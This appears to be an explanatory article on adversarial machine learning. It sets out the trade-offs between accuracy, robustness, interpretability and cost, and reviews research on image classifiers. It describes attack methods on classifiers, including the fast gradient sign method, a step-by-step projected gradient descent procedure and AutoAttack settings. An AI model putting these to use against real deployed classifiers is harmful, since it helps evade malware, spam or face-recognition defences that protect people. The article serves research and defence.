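# Trade-offs between accuracy, robustness, interpretability and cost in designing secure machine learning systems

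## What is being traded: accuracy, resistance to attack, explanation and cost

A machine learning system learns to make predictions from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. One common kind, the classifier, assigns an input such as a photograph, email or program file to one of a fixed set of classes. Antivirus companies, email providers and operators of face-recognition gates all use classifiers that some people stand to gain by fooling. Engineers building these systems want correct answers both on ordinary inputs and under attack, some explanation of those answers, and an acceptable cost and response time. Making a system more resistant to attack often lowers its accuracy or raises its cost, and researchers in secure machine learning have spent more than a decade measuring by how much.

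### Attackers and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a photograph by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, and GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave the photograph a different label.

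Whether such an attack matters depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, since nobody can test a security claim without knowing which attacker it covers. The attacker may want to cause any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and gains nothing if a harmless file is flagged as malicious.

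An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have the model's full internals, to black-box, where they can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting because it allows the strongest attacks, and a defence that survives those will also survive an attacker who knows less. Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering, is that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning and judge a defence by adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that particular defence.

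In this section's examples, the attacker changes inputs that arrive after training. Other attackers tamper with the training data or the model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models, because a hidden trigger planted during training and a sticker placed in front of a camera pose different risks.

### Budgets and norms

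For images, researchers usually express the attacker's power as a perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. They measure the size of a change with a norm, which reduces the changes in all the input values to one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

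The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Each number is a level from 0 to 255, which programmers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2. Its L-infinity budget for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, is 4/255.

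An L2 budget lets the attacker spread a change across many pixels or concentrate it in a few. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a budget of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. A result under one norm is weak evidence about the other, because each of the two CIFAR-10 budgets allows changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, well over the L2 budget of 0.5, while using that whole L2 budget on a single value changes it by about 127 levels, far more than the 8 that the other budget allows.

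Researchers pick these sizes so that no change within the budget should alter the correct label. A large enough budget makes the test meaningless, because an attacker who may move every value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Small norm budgets are also artificial, since real attackers don't measure L2 distances, and a malware author may rewrite as much of a file as they like so long as the malware still runs. Carlini and colleagues accept this but defend the practice, arguing that a model which fails within a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. A model that passes may still fail against a realistic attacker, so passing is only a minimum requirement.

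### Why small changes add up

It may seem odd that changes too small to see could flip a decision. The simplest classifier shows how. A linear classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products and a constant b, and chooses between two classes by whether the total score is positive or negative. An attacker with an L-infinity budget ε who wants to raise the score adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every input then pushes the same way, and the score shifts by

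ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

that is, by epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights.

Take 3,072 inputs, weights all of size 0.02 (some positive, some negative) and ε = 8/255. One input contributes a shift of 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.0006, which is negligible. All of them together contribute 3,072 times that, about 1.93. Suppose the score is a log-odds, as it is in logistic regression, the standard linear method for estimating probabilities. An attacker who pushes the score down by 1.93 then takes a prediction from 80% confidence to 37%, and the label flips. The budget per pixel never grew. The number of pixels did the work, which is why inputs with many dimensions are so exposed. (Under the L2 budget of 0.5, the largest possible shift for the same classifier is 0.5 times the L2 norm of the weights, about 0.55.)

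Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If each value independently moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is about 0.035, roughly 55 times smaller than the attacker's.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on handwritten digits. A logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after they shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction. They then extended the attack to neural networks, which have no single list of weights, by using the sign of the gradient instead. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. It made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training on randomly noised digits barely helped, since the better of two networks trained this way still got 86.2% wrong.

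The linear argument shows that many dimensions are enough to make a model vulnerable, but it is more doubtful that the argument describes what happens inside deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because they believed networks behave almost linearly near any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly and found the opposite. The network was less linear along the attack direction than along random ones.

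### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the standard benchmark attack, changes the input in many short steps and recomputes the gradient of the loss after each one. The loss is a number, computed from the model's output and the correct label, that grows as the prediction gets worse. Its gradient gives, for every input value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. If the network is nonlinear, the gradient can change as the input changes, so many short steps should work better than one long step in a straight line.

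1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Pull any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge, and keep every value within the range that a pixel can have. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then check whether the label has changed.

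Each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where α is the step size, y is the correct label, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and Π is the projection. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made the method standard, used steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. A pixel value of 100 could end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the attack started that pixel at 103 and the gradient stayed positive, the value would go to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection would cut back to 108.

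Projected gradient descent (PGD) is not guaranteed to find the most damaging change to an input within the allowed limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final loss values were close together. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that a few isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

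### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Certified accuracy is the share for which there is a proof that the model's answer stays correct under every change within the budget.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. With the same budget for each attack, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Ideally, robust accuracy would count the inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing that exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so robust accuracy measured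 with an attack is an upper bound, and a weak attack overstates the network's robustness.

To make published figures comparable, Croce and colleagues run every model on their leaderboard through AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, two of them variants of PGD. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust of the 98 models listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

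Certified accuracy, by contrast, is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a proof method may fail to certify an input that is in fact safe. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at an L2 budget of 0.5, using a classifier with 67% clean accuracy. Their guarantee relies on random sampling, so it has a small, adjustable chance of error. Suppose a model classifies 930 of 1,000 test images correctly, 750 of those remain correct under a strong attack, and a proof method certifies 600 at the same budget. The true robust accuracy at that budget is between 60% and 75%.

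"Robustness" here means resistance to deliberate attack. Engineers also use the word for steady performance under natural changes in the data, such as fog, blur or a new camera, but these measures leave that out. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues covers both kinds but scores them differently. For natural corruptions, it averages accuracy over many kinds of damage, since no attacker is searching for the worst one. Averages can almost completely hide the rare failures that an attacker would look for. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

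### Two ways to explain a prediction

Post-hoc explanation methods are applied after training to explain a model's predictions without changing the model. Many of them output an attribution map, which scores how much each input feature contributed to the prediction. A gradient map is an image that shows where the gradient of the model's score or loss with respect to each pixel is large. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model that approximates the outputs near the original input. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. It scores each feature by the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

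An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation method because people can read its intermediate steps. For example, it might predict named concepts such as a bird's beak shape and wing colour, then use only those concepts to classify the bird. Or it might compare parts of the photograph with stored prototypes from the training set.

Explanation and attack use some of the same information. An analyst looks at a gradient to see which pixels mattered, and PGD uses one to decide which way to push each pixel. A readable model is also not necessarily robust. Anyone can inspect all 3,072 weights of the linear classifier above, and an attacker can use those weights to work out how to change each pixel.

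### Three kinds of cost

Claims that a defence is "expensive" often run three things together.

The developer does the training computation before the system goes into use. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked versions of its inputs, mainly increases this computation. With a seven-step PGD attack, each update takes seven gradient computations in addition to the usual one.

A deployed system uses computation for every prediction it makes. The certified classifier of Cohen and colleagues uses a lot because it classifies many randomly noised copies of each input and returns the most frequent answer. With 100 copies, the computation per prediction rises about a hundredfold. Explanations can add more. A gradient map takes roughly one extra pass through the network, while LIME queries the model again for every altered copy of the input.

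Delay, the time a user waits, does not always grow with computation. An operator with enough hardware can run the 100 noisy copies in parallel, which hardly changes the wait. On a single small processor that runs them one after another, the wait grows about a hundredfold. A check run overnight on stored records adds computation but no delay.

Overhead is the extra computation or delay that a defence adds relative to the undefended system, so an overhead figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two it measures. Improving a system in one respect can also make it worse in another. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, and a larger network requires more computation for training and for every prediction.

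### The Pareto front

When designs are compared on several measures, usually no single one is best, but some can still be ruled out. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of designs that no other design dominates, so replacing one of them with a design that is better on one measure means doing worse on another. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, recommends comparing new defences on a Pareto plot. The four designs below are invented.

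| Design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 2% | 1× |
| B | 91% | 60% | 1× |
| C | 89% | 66% | 4× |
| D | 88% | 58% | 2× |

B dominates D because it is more accurate, more robust and needs less computation. A, B and C are all on the Pareto front. A suits a system that nobody has reason to attack. C has six points more robust accuracy than B, but two points less clean accuracy, and it needs four times the computation. Whether C is worth choosing over B depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

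D's exclusion from the front may not hold. The robust accuracies are upper bounds, and a stronger attack might lower B to 50% while leaving D at 58%. The front also depends on which measures the table includes. Suppose that D bases its predictions on named concepts that an analyst can read, and that A, B and C do not. If readability were added to the table, no other design would beat D on every measure, so D would return to the front.

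## Why resisting attack can cost accuracy

Networks trained to resist attack usually do worse on ordinary inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained one CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way and another on images attacked within a budget of 8/255. The ordinary network was 92.2% accurate on clean images, and the robust one was 79.6% accurate.

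Whether a designer can reduce this loss of accuracy depends on its cause. A robust classifier may have to ignore information that predicts the label, and neither more data nor a better training method will then recover the accuracy. Some of the loss is recoverable if it comes from too small a training set or a poor training method. Researchers have proved that each of these causes can occur in simple mathematical models, but they still disagree about which of the models real images resemble.

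### A trade-off that more data cannot remove

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. One of them, the strong feature, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features, the weak ones, follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η (eta) is a small number.

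If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so a classifier built for the highest clean accuracy will use the average and mostly ignore the strong feature.

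An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.06, can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class, which changes its mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as in the other class, and their average gives the correct class about 0.1% of the time. The same budget is far too small to flip the strong feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

A cleverer classifier might combine the features in some other way, but there is a limit that applies to all of them. Call an input consistent if its strong feature matches the label and conflicting if it does not. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unattacked consistent inputs and b its error rate on unattacked conflicting ones. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

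pa + (1 − p)b ≤ δ.

Consider a consistent input with label +1. After the attack its strong feature is still +1, while its weak features look like those of class −1. An unattacked input with these features would be a conflicting member of class −1, for which the answer +1 is an error. The classifier therefore gives the answer +1, which is now correct, at the rate b. By the same reasoning it classifies attacked conflicting inputs correctly at the rate a. Its robust accuracy against this attacker is

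pb + (1 − p)a.

Multiplying the clean-accuracy condition by p/(1 − p) gives pb + p²a/(1 − p) ≤ δp/(1 − p). Because p is at least one half, p²/(1 − p) is at least 1 − p, so the left side is at least the robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is therefore at most δp/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. Of 10,000 inputs, 9,500 are consistent and 500 are conflicting. A clean accuracy of 99% allows 100 errors, and even if all 100 fall on the conflicting inputs, the classifier follows the strong feature in only a fifth of them. The attack makes the 9,500 consistent inputs look like conflicting ones, so the classifier follows the strong feature in a fifth of those too and gets 1,900 right.

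At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the limit is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% can therefore raise robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for slightly larger η, ordinary training of a linear classifier on this problem gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives 95% on both.

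The derivation does not depend on the size of the training set, so the limit holds even with unlimited data. It requires that the strong feature is sometimes wrong (with p = 1 it would be enough by itself), that the weak features of the two classes overlap, and that the budget is at least 2η. Nobody can check these conditions directly for photographs, where the relevant features are complicated functions of many pixels. But Tsipras and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s, where the pixels themselves are the features. As they let an ordinary classifier use more of the weakly predictive pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robust accuracy fell.

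### Non-robust features in photographs

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for weak features of this sort in real images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed each x, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but no longer tends to agree with the label under attack.

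"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) tested whether photographs contain features that help a network classify them but that small perturbations can change. The researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a target class at random, and perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so a picture anyone would recognise as a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images.

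The visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels, so the new network must have learned mostly from the perturbations. What it learned from them also helped it recognise real cats. One possible flaw in this reasoning is that a perturbation might also alter the visible features very slightly in favour of the new label. Ilyas and colleagues cite Gabriel Goh, who measured this effect and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

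They also ran a stricter version that avoids this problem, in which they moved every class to one fixed other class, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled cats. The visible content now predicted the label perfectly in training but indicated the wrong class in the test, so relying on it would lower the score. The network still got 43.7%. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into a few broad classes, the random version gave 87.9% and the stricter one 64.4%.

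If photographs contain features that are predictive but easy to reverse, a robust network can't use them and may lose some accuracy as a result. How much it loses depends on how accurate it can be using robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues point out that on some problems robust features are enough for perfect accuracy, yet ordinary training still picks up non-robust ones. Their experiment therefore explains why ordinary networks are vulnerable, but it doesn't establish that resisting attack has to reduce accuracy.

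Later work has questioned how widely the explanation applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test of usefulness. If non-robust features are as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use no predictive features and calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of network weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for such cases. Fixing a blind spot removes no information about the label, so it should not in itself make the network less accurate.

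### Robust learning can need more examples

In other problems, an accurate and robust classifier exists but is hard to find from a limited number of examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, one centred on θ and the other on −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size. Each coordinate of a point also has normal noise, whose standard deviation σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). With many dimensions, the noise in any single coordinate can therefore be much larger than the signal.

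One labelled example is enough here for 99% clean accuracy, using a linear classifier whose weights are the example multiplied by its label. Reaching 99% robust accuracy takes about ε²√d examples, for attack budgets ε between roughly d^(−1/4) and 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough and that no learning method can succeed with fewer, up to constants and a factor of log d.

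A rough calculation shows where ε²√d comes from. Suppose the weights of the linear classifier are the average of n labelled examples. Each of the d coordinates of a new input then contributes about 1 to the score in the right direction, for a total of about d. Each weight is a signal of about 1 plus noise of about σ/√n. When the noise is larger than the signal, the absolute weights add up to about dσ/√n, so the attacker can shift the score by about εdσ/√n. To keep this shift below d, n has to exceed ε²σ². With σ proportional to d^(1/4), this threshold is proportional to ε²√d. Noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary inputs because it mostly cancels out, but an attacker can choose changes to the input whose effects add up across all the weights.

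At a fixed budget, an input with four times as many values needs twice as many examples. This can't be converted into a number of photographs because the constants are unknown. The noise in photographs, unlike the noise in the model, also isn't independent from pixel to pixel.

The structure of the data can also remove the need for extra training examples. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second problem in which every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value back to +1 or −1 undoes every small change, so it needs no more examples than ordinary learning does. Scanned digits are nearly all black or white, and on MNIST, the standard collection of them, rounding alone gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. This shortcut does not work for colour photographs such as those in CIFAR-10.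 An adversarially trained network classified all of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images.

### How correct extra examples can raise the error

In Schmidt's model, a shortage of data lowers robust accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also lower clean accuracy, even when a perfect predictor exists and every training label is right. The paper studied models that predict a number from a weighted sum of the inputs and have more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the examples exactly, and training chooses the one with the smallest L2 norm.

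An example with three inputs shows the effect. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, so x₂ is irrelevant, and x₁ and x₂ vary around zero with variances 1 and 9. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are also (0, 0, 1). These weights miss the effect of x₁, so the expected squared error is 1.

Adversarial training adds more examples with correct labels, represented here by (1, 1, 0) with the target 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). These weights now capture half of the effect of x₁, but they also put a false weight of 0.5 on x₂, which varies a great deal. The expected squared error is 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5, which is 2.5 times what it was before the correctly labelled example was added.

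The harm comes from a mismatch between training's bias toward small weights and the way the inputs vary. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it can't occur if the inputs vary equally in every direction, or if the examples are numerous and varied enough to determine every weight. So it should disappear with enough data.

Unlabelled data can prevent much of this loss of accuracy. In robust self-training, an ordinarily trained model first labels a large number of unlabelled inputs. The developer then trains a robust model to fit the original and attacked examples while staying close to those labels. In the case above, many sets of weights fit both examples. With plentiful unlabelled inputs, the set whose predictions stay closest to those of the original model is (0.9, 0.1, 1). Its expected squared error is 0.1, lower than that of either earlier set. The unlabelled inputs add the information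 that x₂ varies a lot, so a wrong weight on it causes large errors.

For linear models without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training never increases the clean error and makes the robust error equal to the clean error. Image classification doesn't satisfy those conditions, so the evidence there is experimental. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) had already found that self-training removed most of the loss of accuracy in an artificial problem with a staircase-shaped function. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues added unlabelled photographs from a larger collection and got better clean and robust accuracy than plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried. Because they made this comparison with adversarial training rather than ordinary training, it shows that the method reduces the loss of accuracy, but not that it eliminates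 it.

They also found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images, which suggests that it might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues, however, had reported that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it only as the training set grew. Both sets of measurements stop at the size of the available data, so what would happen with unlimited data is a guess.

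### Are the classes far enough apart?

People classify photographs accurately, and changes within the usual perturbation limits don't alter their answers. Raghunathan and colleagues take this as a reason to think that an accurate and robust classifier exists. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered this argument by noting that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks. This may be because the machines use brittle features that people ignore, in which case people would themselves be an example of the trade-off.

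In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measure distances between images instead of relying on evidence from people. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each new input to the class with the nearest member, counting every input that could ever occur. An input from class A is at distance zero from A and at least 2r from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from A and more than r from the rest, so the classifier labels it correctly. The classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against any change smaller than r.

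They then measured the smallest L-infinity distance between images of different classes in four collections. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.

| Collection | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual budget | Training distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
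| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

The argument requires images of different classes to be more than twice the attacker's budget apart, which holds in all four collections. In CIFAR-10, any two images of different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness levels in at least one value, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a handful of images, including duplicates with different labels. They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent, and that Tsipras and colleagues' problem differs from real images because its classes overlap.

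But the proof requires a gap between classes across all images that could occur, and the measurements cover only the images in the collections. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare. In high dimensions, however, a sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap.

The model of Tsipras and colleagues is an example. In a sample of 50,000 inputs drawn from it with the numbers used above, two inputs with opposite labels differ by a random amount in each of 10,000 weak features, and at least one of those differences is almost certain to be large. A short calculation shows that, with near certainty, every such pair in the sample will differ by more than 4 in some feature, compared with a budget of 0.06. The sample would pass the separation test far more easily than CIFAR-10 does, yet no classifier with 99% clean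 accuracy on new inputs can have a robust accuracy above 19%.

The measured distances show that images with contradictory labels are rare in these collections, but they are much weaker evidence that the trade-off is absent.

Yang and colleagues have better evidence that training methods cause part of the loss. They tested dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on the peculiarities of its examples. On SVHN, they added it to TRADES, a robust training method with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both could not have risen if the network had already been at the limit set by an inherent trade-off, so some of the original loss was avoidable. The ordinary network, also with dropout, still had a higher clean accuracy of 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, adding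 dropout to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

### A classifier can exist and still be too large

Even if the classes are separated for every image that could occur, no one can build the classifier in the proof, because it compares each input with all possible members of every class. A practical network has to approximate it with a limited number of weights.

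Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, studied how many weights a network needs to resist attacks on new inputs. They considered well-separated data with two classes and networks of ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network only moderately larger than it needs to be to fit its training set can classify that set correctly even under attack. On new inputs, however, attacks can still cause errors in a fixed share of cases unless the network's size grows exponentially with the number of input values, d.

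A network can fit a training set under attack by giving the right answer only in a small region around each example. To resist attack on new inputs, it must follow the boundary between the classes everywhere inputs occur, and in many dimensions that boundary can have an enormous number of folds.

This result is compatible with that of Yang and colleagues. Both assume separated classes, and a robust classifier can exist even if it has to be large. But the exponential size requirement can't apply to every problem with separated classes. If each class is one tight cluster and the clusters are far apart, a linear classifier is enough. The requirement applies to the hardest cases, and nobody has shown that photographs are among them.

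Li and colleagues also show that if the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions inside the larger space, a network whose size is exponential in k is enough. Photographs probably have such a structure, because random pixels almost never look like a photograph. The network needed could then be far smaller, since e²⁰ is about 485 million while e³⁰⁷² has more than 1,300 digits. But designers can't use the formula to choose a network size, because its exponent contains an unknown constant and k is uncertain for real image collections. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks withstood attack better, which is consistent with either a modest size requirement or an enormous one.

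### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Newer results mostly refine these explanations. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) studies networks trained in the ordinary way, by minimising error on the training set. One of its theorems implies that such a network may have low robust accuracy on new inputs if the training data become harder to fit once an attacker has perturbed them. Training picks up simple features that fit easily and leaves out more complex robust ones. Real images seem to meet the condition, because networks need more capacity to fit attacked images than clean ones. The theorem explains why ordinary networks are vulnerable, but it doesn't quantify how much accuracy is lost by making them robust.

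Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, argues that some disagreements in the literature come from different definitions. A model that gives every input the same label never changes its answer under attack, so it is perfectly stable and useless. Robust accuracy, which compares answers with the true labels, doesn't reward it in this way. Liu relates the quantities by a formula. If A is clean accuracy and S is the share of answers that stay the same after a perturbation, then

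robust accuracy = A × S + (1 − A)(1 − S).

With S = 0.4, raising clean accuracy from 90% to 95% lowers robust accuracy from 42% to 41%. The formula assumes that all classes are equally common and that the model predicts each equally often. Balanced benchmarks roughly meet these conditions. The formula fits deliberate attacks less well, because its second term counts wrong answers that the perturbation happens to correct, and an attacker has no reason to correct anything. Without that term, higher clean accuracy at the same stability always means higher robust accuracy. The trade-off in this formula therefore applies more to random or fixed disturbances than to attacks.

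Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 seems to bring no gain in robustness. They looked at training images so close to the network's decision boundary that an attacker could push them across it with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Perturbing these images less during training barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Perturbing the other images less made the network much less robust. Fully perturbing the images near the boundary apparently complicates the boundary without helping the network generalize to new inputs. The experiments used only one network design, but if the finding holds up, this part of the accuracy loss comes from the training method rather than from robustness itself.

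Wang and colleagues also prove that unlabelled examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning in Schmidt's model. The number needed grows in proportion to √d, about as fast as the number of labelled examples in Schmidt's result. The proof assumes that the unlabelled examples are new and drawn independently from the same two clouds. Researchers who want a fair comparison often allow no extra data and instead use altered copies of the training images. Those copies are not independent, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

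### Separating the causes in a given system

No classifier can be robustly correct on two inputs with different labels if they are less than twice the budget apart. An attacker who starts from either input can reach the point halfway between them, and a classifier can give that point only one label. A designer can easily search the data for such pairs, but, as the calculation on Tsipras's model shows, finding none is only weak evidence that robustness will not reduce accuracy.

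High robust accuracy on training data with low robust accuracy on test data is also weak evidence of a trade-off in the underlying problem, because a large network can memorise a finite training set under attack whether or not there is one. A more useful test is to train an ordinary and a robust model on increasing shares of the data and compare their clean accuracy. If the difference keeps shrinking, more examples will probably help, and unlabelled ones may be enough. If it levels off, the designer can still try a larger network or a better training method before treating the remaining difference as unavoidable.

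The budget determines which features count as non-robust. In Tsipras's model, a weak feature is safe to use if the attacker can move it by much less than η. In Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, training against a budget of 2/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 12.6 points at 8/255. A designer who sets the budget higher than the real attacker's ability gives up predictive features without gaining security.

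## Measuring what robustness costs in accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues trained an ordinary network and a robust one on the same images, so they could measure the 12.6-point drop in accuracy that came with robustness. Most published robust models have no ordinary counterpart trained the same way. Their developers report clean and robust accuracy, but if a defended model gets 84% of clean images right, readers can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by two points or ten.

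To measure how much accuracy a defence loses, an engineer first fixes the threat model, including the norm and maximum size of the perturbations, and chooses an undefended reference model. The engineer then runs a strong attack on the defended model and reports its clean and robust accuracy next to the reference model's clean accuracy. A weak attack exaggerates the benefit of the defence, and the choice of reference model can make the apparent loss of accuracy several times larger or smaller.

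### AutoAttack

PGD has settings, mainly the step size and number of steps, and developers testing their own defence have little incentive to find the settings that lower its accuracy most. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) removed that choice by combining four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model.

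The first attack, Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts its own step size. For a budget of 8 levels, it starts with steps of 16 levels, which the projection cuts back where necessary. It runs for 100 steps and checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. In Croce and Hein's tests, PGD with a fixed step size tended to level off early, so a large number of steps is poor evidence that an attack was strong.

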